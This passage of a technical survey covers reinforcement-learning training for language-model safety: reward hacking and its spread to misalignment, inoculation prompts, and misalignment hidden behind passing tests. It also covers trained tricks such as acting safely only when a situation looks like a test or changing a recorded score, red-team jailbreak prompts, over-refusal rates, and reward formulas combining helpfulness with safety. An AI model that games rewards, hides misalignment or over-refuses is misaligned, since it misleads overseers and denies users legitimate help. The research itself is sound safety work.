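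One of Jose and Stastny's prompts included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding it does less to strengthen dishonesty in general. The method therefore limits the wider misalignment that cheating can cause, but it does not prevent the cheating, and permission can even make a model learn to cheat faster.

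The replication by Golechha and colleagues didn't show the same benefit. They trained one Olmo model with each of six prompts, and the models with the highest rates of misconduct in the two office scenarios were trained with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method because each prompt had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs.

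Documents of the same kind did have an effect when they linked reward hacking to a new trait. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge moral questions by consequences judged them that way more often after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. A model's stated approval of cheating is therefore poor evidence of how learning to cheat will change it.

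Inoculation can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it meant the opposite of the training prompt. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. After GPT-4o was trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as code.

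Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Hidden misalignment was less common when the training text came from the model itself, as it does in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear. Low scores on ordinary tests therefore can't rule out that misalignment spread after training on code, including in the experiment without hints.

### Cheating in simpler environments

In small artificial tasks, researchers can measure the intended reward directly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games. Each game has a reward that the model sees and a hidden score for what the designers want.

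In a boat race, the model is meant to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows on the track. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 points. Their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the models showed no such gap between reward and hidden score. In games where the reward measured what the designers wanted, training sometimes worked well.

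More precise credit for each step, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't fix the problem. The models found the exploit early and almost never tried the intended strategy, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce. The mechanism behind the safety buffer, in which a model learns only from its own attempts, can therefore preserve a bad strategy as well as refusals. But the prompts didn't state the goal of each game, so some of the failures may reflect confusion about the task.

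*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four "vulnerability games" that models could exploit by behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, exaggerating their confidence in an answer, copying text to raise an automatic score, or changing their own recorded score. Models often learned these tricks while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The tricks carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they also passed from one model to another through supervised fine-tuning. In several cases, they were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning.

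### Which conditions separate the results

The refusal studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cho and colleagues measured answers to plain harmful requests and found little change after RLVR. Yang and colleagues also found little change in refusals, except when they made the model search first. Cho and colleagues didn't test anything comparable, so their results don't show that a mathematics model would still refuse under a similar trigger.

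What the model learns probably matters too. Finding exactly what a user asked for is a useful step in carrying out a harmful request, whereas solving an equation usually isn't. Search skill can therefore become dangerous even if the model refuses as often as before. Learning to reason at length is a less obvious risk, but it gives the model more chances to find reasons not to refuse. The source of the training text also matters. Models that imitated other models' reasoning usually lost more of their safety than models that learned from their own answers.

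The starting model seems to affect the spread of cheating more than the hints do. In two experiments, GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no spread when it found the cheats by itself, and only a minimal increase when Golechha and colleagues described them in the prompt. Olmo and Llama models with similar prompts became more misaligned. GPT-OSS-120B isn't immune in general, though, because it became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code.

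Disobedience doesn't explain the difference either. In the experiment without hints, the researchers later added a prompt that strongly condemned cheating. The models soon cheated again despite it, but they still showed almost no other misconduct. The variety of the tasks could have mattered, because a model that needs many different tricks may learn them as separate skills instead of coming to act like a cheat in general. But Anthropic's production tasks were probably varied too, and misconduct spread widely there.

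## Adding a safety term to the reward

Developers usually counter harm under a helpfulness reward by adding a second score for safety. The simplest method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \nu\, c(x,y)$$

Here *r* is the helpfulness score, *c* is the cost, which is above zero for harmful answers, and ν is a weight that the developers choose before training.

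### How large the weight has to be

In the earlier example, the reference model answers a harmful request 5% of the time. Answering scores 2 for helpfulness and refusing scores 0, so training with β = 0.5 raises the share of harmful answers to 74%. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of +1 to answering and −1 to refusing. The combined reward is then 2 − ν for answering and ν for refusing, so answering scores 2 − 2ν more than refusing.

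| Weight ν | Lead of answering over refusing | Odds of answering multiplied by | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 55 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1.41 | −0.82 | 0.19 | 1% |
| 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.1% |

A weight of 0.5 still leaves more than five times as many harmful answers as the reference model gave. A weight of 1 only cancels the incentive to answer, so the rate of harmful answers stays at the original 5%. Reducing it further takes a larger weight, about 1.41 for a 1% rate.

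The break-even weight is the helpfulness lead divided by the difference in cost, here 2/2 = 1. A looser KL penalty makes harmful answers more common below this weight and rarer above it. At β = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 gives 89% harmful answers, while a weight of 1.41 gives fewer than 0.1%.

Each prompt has its own break-even weight, but the formula applies one weight to all of them. If answering another harmful request scores 4 points higher than refusing, with the same costs and the same 5% starting rate, a weight of 1.41 leaves 36% of the answers harmful.

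Raising the weight to cover such prompts creates a different problem. Only differences in combined reward between answers matter, so the cost model's dividing line between safe and unsafe, at zero, has no effect. Suppose a useful answer to an innocent question has a cost of −1 and a refusal has a cost of −1.6. Both are safe, and the useful answer scores one point higher on helpfulness. At ν = 2, the refusal's combined reward is still 0.2 points higher, because the formula rewards making a safe answer safer.

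### Seven fixed weights

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

The weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. The weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the researchers' method, which adjusts the weight during training, improved on both. They attribute its advantage to this adjustment, which reduces the weight when the average cost is low enough, whereas a fixed weight keeps pushing costs down.

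This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the adaptive weight settles at some final value, a run that used that value throughout would have the same optimal policy, because the optimum depends only on the reward and β. The best fixed weight may therefore lie between two values that the researchers tested, such as 1 and 2. The adaptive method may also benefit from the order of training, since real runs stop before they reach the optimum. Either way, a developer who uses a fixed weight has to repeat an expensive training run to find a good value.

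### Gates

A gate avoids choosing an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety by using only one of the two scores for any given answer. Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 are the best-known early example. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and combined its safety score $R_s$ and helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, as follows:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

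Meta then undid the squashing of the scores into the range from 0 to 1, standardised the results and subtracted the KL penalty.

Helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt, so answering loses the two-point lead it had in the earlier example. But if the safety model rates a curt refusal and a thoughtful safe reply equally safe, both earn the same reward, which therefore doesn't push the model toward the thoughtful one.

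On an untagged prompt, the safety score affects the reward only when it is below 0.15. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The other 45% would receive their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt.

The gate also creates a sudden jump in reward. If two answers to an untagged prompt both have a helpfulness score of 0.9, but their safety scores are 0.14 and 0.16, the first earns 0.14 and the second earns 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to get just past the safety threshold, but only weakly to go further.

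*AUDITPLAN* (2026) rewards safe answers only when they follow a correct plan, to discourage refusals that are safe only by luck. The model first writes a plan that identifies any threat in the request, and then answers. After a correct plan, a safe answer earns a base reward of +2 and an unsafe answer earns −2. A safe answer after a wrong plan earns −0.5, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

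However, when the plan is wrong, the base reward is higher for an unsafe answer (0) than for a safe one (−0.5). The full reward also includes weighted terms for safety and other qualities, and the safety term has to be large enough to reverse that order. The gate therefore reduces the dependence on weights but does not remove it.

### Rules that a model can check

Mu and colleagues also added a safety term to the helpfulness reward, but they based it on a set of explicit rules instead of a single safety score. Their rule-based reward (RBR) starts from a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy specifies whether each kind of request should get a firm refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or a full answer. For example, the model should answer a request to classify a hateful text but refuse a request to write one.

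The researchers broke the policy down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it states the model can't comply, or that it criticises the user. They did this because language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to each proposition. Its probability of "yes" is called a feature. Other features combine the propositions into classes, such as an ideal answer, an acceptable answer with flaws in style, or one with disallowed content. Firm refusals have 20 features in all.

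The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features, $\phi_i$, to the helpfulness score:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

To set the weights, the researchers used the policy to rank four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, including the ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed answers described earlier. They then minimised a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which the policy ranks $y_a$ above $y_b$:

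$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer at 2 and the ideal refusal at 0. For the loss to be zero, the rules must score the refusal at least three points higher than the dangerous answer. If they score it only 2.5 points higher, the refusal leads by half a point overall and the loss is 0.5, so fitting keeps changing the weights.

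Unlike a weight chosen in advance, the fitted weights therefore depend on how much higher the helpfulness model scores the wrong answer than the right one. In the earlier example, with β = 0.5, rewarding a refusal one point more than a harmful answer would cut harmful answers from 5% to 0.7%. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are few weights.

### Rules compared with human safety ratings

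Mu and colleagues compared RBR-PPO, trained on this total reward, with Human-PPO, whose reward model also learned from human ratings of answers to safety-related prompts. Their baseline, Helpful-PPO, was trained only for helpfulness.

| Test | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: not unsafe | 93.64% | 100.00% | 97.27% |
| Human evaluation: not over-refusing | 98.13% | 84.70% | 97.01% |
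| Unsafe WildChat prompts: not unsafe | 69.34% | 99.82% | 96.03% |
| Safe XSTest prompts: not over-refusing | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In the human evaluation, Human-PPO refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for RBR-PPO. The researchers summarise the trade-off between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which weights them equally. RBR-PPO scored 97.1 and Human-PPO scored 91.7.

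Giving equal importance to avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals is hard to justify for dangerous requests. On WildChat prompts that an automatic filter had marked as unsafe, RBR-PPO gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, about 20 times as often as Human-PPO. A developer worried about weapons might prefer Human-PPO even though it refuses too much, but a developer building a writing assistant might not.

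The human evaluators were researchers on the team, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. The WildChat and XSTest figures are based on the same kind of propositions that RBR-PPO was trained on. On WildChat, two other automatic graders rated Human-PPO safer than RBR-PPO, and rated both much safer than Helpful-PPO.

The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, in a smaller model. They gave an ideal answer +1, disallowed content −1, and other classes values in between. With these weights, 96.2% of answers were free of disallowed content, and the model refused 9.7% of safe requests. Multiplying the weights by ten raised these figures to 98.6% and 12.3%. With the fitted weights, they were 94.5% and 6.3%. The fitted weights mainly reduced over-refusal, but they also made the model somewhat less safe.

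Rules can correct a reward model that is too cautious as well as one that is too permissive. When Mu and colleagues added rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, refusals of safe requests fell from 24.7% to 8.3% in the smaller model, but answers with disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

The method needs much less human labelling than Human-PPO. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. The method also suits qualities that people can write down as simple checks, and it is harder to write such checks for a good essay than for a good refusal.

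### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different combination for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that rewards the safest useful answer instead of teaching the model only when to refuse. One reward model gives each answer a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

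$$R = h \cdot s$$

The helpfulness score credits an answer for doing what the user asked, or for serving the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from supervised examples to answer fully, give only general information, or decline and redirect.

Refusal training had left OpenAI's earlier model o3 sensitive to wording. When asked neutrally how to wire and power the ignition of a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave detailed specifications, but it refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the neutral version, but suggested relevant safety standards and offered to help with a checklist for suppliers.

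Some invented scores for a dangerous request show the difference between multiplying the two reward terms and adding them. The sum is divided by two to keep it between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| General answer with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
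| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the reward is the average of the helpfulness and safety scores, the dangerous instructions receive almost as much as the bare refusal, and making them more detailed would raise their reward. If it is the product, they receive nothing however helpful they are. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 increases the product by 0.1 × *s*, where *s* is the safety score, so the increase is zero for a severe violation and 0.1 for a safe answer.

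The product is also low for a refusal that offers the user nothing, even though such a refusal is perfectly safe. The score for indirect help is therefore essential. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, if answering earns 0 and refusing earns 0.1, harmful answers fall only from 5% to 4.1%. If refusing earns 0.6, they fall to 1.6%. If refusing also earned 0, training would not favor it over giving the dangerous instructions.

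In the table, the answer with some risky detail receives four times the reward of the bare refusal, so training could favour a partial violation over a refusal until the model learns to write refusals that the helpfulness model rates well. A safety score that falls steeply for small violations would reduce this risk.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves that when the task reward can only be 0 or 1, multiplying it by a second reward is equivalent to a gate that gives a bonus only for correct answers. With a continuous task reward, multiplying acts as a soft gate with no threshold. The paper tested a reward for short answers, not safe ones, and found that multiplying shortened answers without lowering the task reward compared with ordinary GRPO.

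### What safe-completion training achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which ask for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

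That scale favours the new method, because it scores a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. Human reviewers provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

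The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

The controlled experiment is strong evidence for safe completions as a whole, but weak evidence that multiplying the two scores helps, because the baseline wasn't trained with a weighted sum of the same scores and the supervised examples changed along with the reward. Comparing a sum with a product, with everything else fixed, would show how much the formula matters.

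OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, report that the model improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both in responding safely to unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. In a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for making the model more robust. In addition to the model's refusals, it uses separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse.

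These measurements describe the finished model, so they can't separate the effect of a better reward formula from the effects of better data or other changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Balancing the gradients

Sums, gates and products all combine the two scores into a single reward for training. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which Li and colleagues proposed alongside the PPO-H baseline, instead computes one PPO update for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then looks for a combination that improves both.

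Suppose a model has only two parameters, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−0.5, 1). The two objectives conflict on the first parameter, because increasing it makes the model more helpful but less harmless.

An older technique, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length:

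$$\min_{\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_m} \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \nabla J_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i = 1$$

In the example, this gives helpfulness a weight of 0.54 and harmlessness 0.46, for a combined direction of about (0.31, 0.46). Multiplying the matching entries of an objective's gradient and this direction, then adding the results, gives the rate at which that objective improves. The rate is 0.31 for helpfulness and −0.15 + 0.46 = 0.31 for harmlessness.

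A fixed weighting can also work here, but it is not guaranteed to. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, the direction is (0.625, 0.25), and harmlessness gets worse at a rate of 0.06.

MGDA's weakness is that it improves all objectives at the same rate, even if one is nearly at its best and another could still improve a lot. A short gradient, often a sign that an objective has little left to gain, also has the most influence on the shortest weighted average of the gradients. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length raised to a power *p* before finding that average. If the harmlessness gradient is ten times as long as the helpfulness gradient, and both receive some weight, harmlessness then improves ten times as fast as helpfulness with *p* = 1 and a hundred times as fast with *p* = 2.

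GAPO stops at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves both objectives. The model may still do a lot of harm at that point. For example, if it gives harmful answers 30% of the time and every way of reducing them would slightly lower the helpfulness score, GAPO leaves the model as it is, even though many developers would accept the lower score in exchange for less harm.

The guarantee also requires exact gradients and very small steps, but PPO estimates its gradients from samples. To save memory, Li and colleagues computed the weights using only the gradients of the model's last layer, so the chosen direction might still make one objective worse through changes in other layers.

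### GAPO's results

Li and colleagues trained all the following models from the same Mistral-7B model, with the same prompts and scoring models. PPO-S uses only the harmlessness score, and Fast RL is an earlier method that adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training.

| Method | Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless rate, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | Harmless rate, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
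| Starting model | 2.33 | 69.24% | 5.75 | 75.17% |
| PPO-H | 9.52 | 38.88% | 9.44 | 51.25% |
| PPO-S | −7.21 | 99.48% | −2.53 | 99.83% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.35% | 7.62 | 75.82% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 79.79% | 12.37 | 86.82% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 79.64% | 10.90 | 84.00% |
| GAPO, *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 83.82% | 12.56 | 89.49% |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 82.19% | 12.87 | 88.88% |

With *p* = 1, GAPO cut harmful answers on PKU-SafeRLHF from 31% to 16% and still achieved most of PPO-H's gain in helpfulness. PPO-S almost eliminated harmful answers, but only by refusing most prompts.

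The comparison with PPO-H is stronger evidence for adding any reasonable safety objective than for balancing gradients. Fast RL came within about four percentage points of GAPO's harmless rate on both datasets, and the results have no error bars. The cost model is also a less independent measure of GAPO than of PPO-H, because GAPO was trained directly against it. In the separate GPT-4o evaluation, GAPO with *p* = 1 did better than Safe RLHF on both goals, which supports the ranking of those two methods.

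A variant called P-GAPO lets developers weight each objective. It scales both gradients to length one and adds them using those weights. With fairly even weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it mostly gave a better trade-off than an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, but the ordinary sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO also loses the guarantee that both objectives will improve. In the two-parameter example, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would make harmlessness worse.

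### Several rewards in GRPO

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so developers who combine rewards must also choose whether to add them before or after that comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) added them before in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. They trained a small network to score answers from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and weighted the four scores equally. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on prompts designed to draw out bad answers.

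The smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and its other scores rose too. However, the network that supplied the reward also scored the results. All the prompts were adversarial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models began refusing ordinary requests.

Equal weights give helpfulness and safety equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 for each. With equal weights, the totals are 9 and 2, so GRPO gives the dangerous answer a positive advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which GRPO improves one objective at the expense of the others. It rescales each reward according to its variance so that all contribute evenly.

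*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second problem with adding the rewards before normalizing them. If a prompt has two answers and one earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets two goals or only one, because normalization discards the size of the gap in total reward.

Their method compares the answers on each reward separately and adds the results afterwards:

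$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward *k* among the answers to the prompt. Before a final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, an answer that beats the other on both goals now gets twice the advantage of one that beats it on a single goal.

When the weights are equal, the helpfulness and safety terms cancel out for the dangerous answer and the refusal. Giving safety any more weight than helpfulness favours the refusal, so the weights work as expected. But the method discards the size of the gap on each reward, so a trivial difference in safety, such as 0.98 against 1.00, can cancel a large difference in helpfulness.

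Liu and colleagues found that their method beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it raised one model's accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO, and more answers stayed within a length limit. None of these tasks included a safety reward.

They also found that weighting the rewards can fail when one is much easier to earn than another, because the model concentrates on the easy one. Their solution is to give the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. A model can easily earn a safety reward by refusing everything, so following this advice would mean rewarding safety only when the answer is also useful. Llama 2's gate did not do this on risky prompts, whereas OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so the effect of each depends on the other.

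Normalising the rewards separately doesn't remove conflict between the objectives. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method still merges the rewards into one advantage before the update, so it implicitly weights them, and the gradients of conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rewards which tend to rise together strengthen each other's influence on the total. Suppose a developer gives safety and two measures of helpfulness equal weight and scales each to a variance of one. If each helpfulness measure has a correlation of −0.5 with safety, the covariance between safety and the total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. By the covariance rule, the total reward then gives no initial push towards safer answers, even though safety has a third of the weight.

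## Treating safety as a constraint

A developer who gives safety a fixed weight learns only after training how much harm that weight allows. In constrained methods, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the weight until the model meets the limit. The aim is to make answers as helpful as possible within that limit.

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, brought this approach to language models from safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems to earn reward while keeping the damage they cause within a set limit. Most later constrained methods modify the *Safe RLHF* algorithm.

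### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A limit on harm needs a fixed point on the scale of harm. Comparisons can't supply one, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model on two kinds of label: which of two answers is more harmful, and whether each answer is harmful at all. Let $y_w$ now be the more harmful answer, and let *s* be +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss is

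$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, which has a cost of zero. A cost of +2 therefore implies an 88% chance that annotators would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −2 implies a 12% chance.

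If the cost model gives two harmful answers costs of −1 and −3 and ranks them correctly, the comparison term adds 0.13 to the loss. The two label terms add 1.31 and 3.05, so training pushes both costs up towards positive values, which indicate harm.

In the first round of training, the cost model correctly predicted 74% of the harm comparisons and 96% of the harm labels on held-out data. Both comparisons and labels seem to matter, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. This is probably because comparisons show which of two harmful answers is worse, so the policy can improve before it produces a fully safe answer.

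Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Among *k* answers to a prompt there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels, so a safe answer might get a positive cost merely because the other answers were even safer. However, the loss above includes both labels with every comparison, so each label counts *k* − 1 times. If all the answers are safe and the least safe one has a cost of zero, each comparison pushes that cost up with a gradient of at most 0.5, while the matching label pushes it down with a gradient of 0.5. The problem therefore doesn't arise when training can adjust each answer's cost freely, though a network with shared parameters can still make such mistakes.

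### The constraint and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues start from that goal but consider it too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The constant *d* sets how strict the limit is. With *d* = 3, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns this into a problem without a constraint:

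$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \big[\, J_R - \lambda J_C \,\big]$$

For any value of the Lagrange multiplier λ, the policy maximises *r* − λ*c*, the same combined reward as with a fixed weight, but λ changes during training.

In each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. Two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, then provide separate advantages. PPO computes a clipped objective from each, subtracts λ times the cost objective from the reward objective, and divides the result by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge updates. The researchers also mix in some supervised training on ordinary instructions. Finally, the multiplier changes according to

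$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

where α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs provides the estimate of $J_C$. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The logarithm keeps it positive.

### Five updates on the refusal example

The earlier example starts at 5% compliance, with a two-point lead for complying and β = 0.5. With costs of +1 for complying and −1 for refusing, the average cost is 2*p* − 1 when a share *p* of the answers comply. Limiting harmful answers to 1% therefore means limiting the average cost to −0.98, so *d* = 0.98.

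The table starts at λ = 0.5, as the second round of Safe RLHF did, and assumes that the policy reaches its optimum between updates. It uses α = 5, more than a hundred times the values in Safe RLHF, to show the pattern in a few steps.

| Update | Multiplier λ | Harmful answers | Average cost minus the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 28% | +0.540 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.13% | −0.017 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.42% | −0.012 |
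| 3 | 1.48 | 0.76% | −0.005 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 0.93% | −0.001 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.98% | −0.0003 |

The first update overshoots because the model is far over the limit. The multiplier almost quadruples, and harmful answers nearly disappear. The multiplier then falls towards 1.41, where exactly 1% of the answers are harmful. The earlier calculation gave the same value for a fixed weight.

Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost before dividing by 1 + λ, which makes the effective KL coefficient β(1 + λ)/2. In the example, this stronger penalty would raise the final multiplier slightly, to 1.52, and leave the harmful share at 1%.

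Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, explain why there is a single balance to find by proving that the optimal policy's average cost never rises as the multiplier λ increases. The average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If λ is too low, the policy therefore breaks the limit, and if λ is too high, the policy gives up helpfulness unnecessarily. If no policy can meet the limit, as when it requires an average cost below −1 in this example, λ rises forever.

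A 1% limit can be converted into a limit on average cost only because the example has just two possible costs. Real cost models give a wide range of scores, so a limit of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three successive rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran constrained PPO training. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

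Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. Human judges' choices implied that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness, and GPT-4's choices gave similar results. In the third round, the model was already safe enough to meet the limit, and training mainly improved helpfulness.

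Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training data. They needed new prompts because the models had already learned to handle most of the existing safety prompts. Some attacks used role-play, and others hid a harmful request inside a formatting instruction. The first-round model, for instance, wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race. Models also often refused a request but still gave the harmful information. When a user asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model said it could not answer and then described suitable knives and guns.

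Dai and colleagues credit the red-team prompts with making the later models more harmless. This is plausible, because a cost model can penalise a harmful answer only if the policy produces one during training. But the round that introduced red-team prompts also tightened the limit, and no run tested either change alone. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty started again from zero and allowed the policy to move further from Alpaca-7B.

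The evaluation set may also make the final model look safer than it is. It included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, and the researchers had trained on the rest. The 2.45% rate is therefore better evidence about familiar kinds of attack than about new ones.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. If 10% of a model's answers have a cost of +3 and 90% have a cost of −1, the average is −0.6, which meets a limit of zero. With these costs, up to 25% of the answers could be harmful. If the safe answers became even safer, with a cost of −2, the same limit would allow 40%.

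Training can push a model to meet a limit on average harm while still complying with some harmful prompts. The multiplier on the harm penalty is the same for all prompts, as a fixed weight would be, so complying still earns a higher net reward on some harmful ones. Extra caution on other prompts then brings the average down to the limit.

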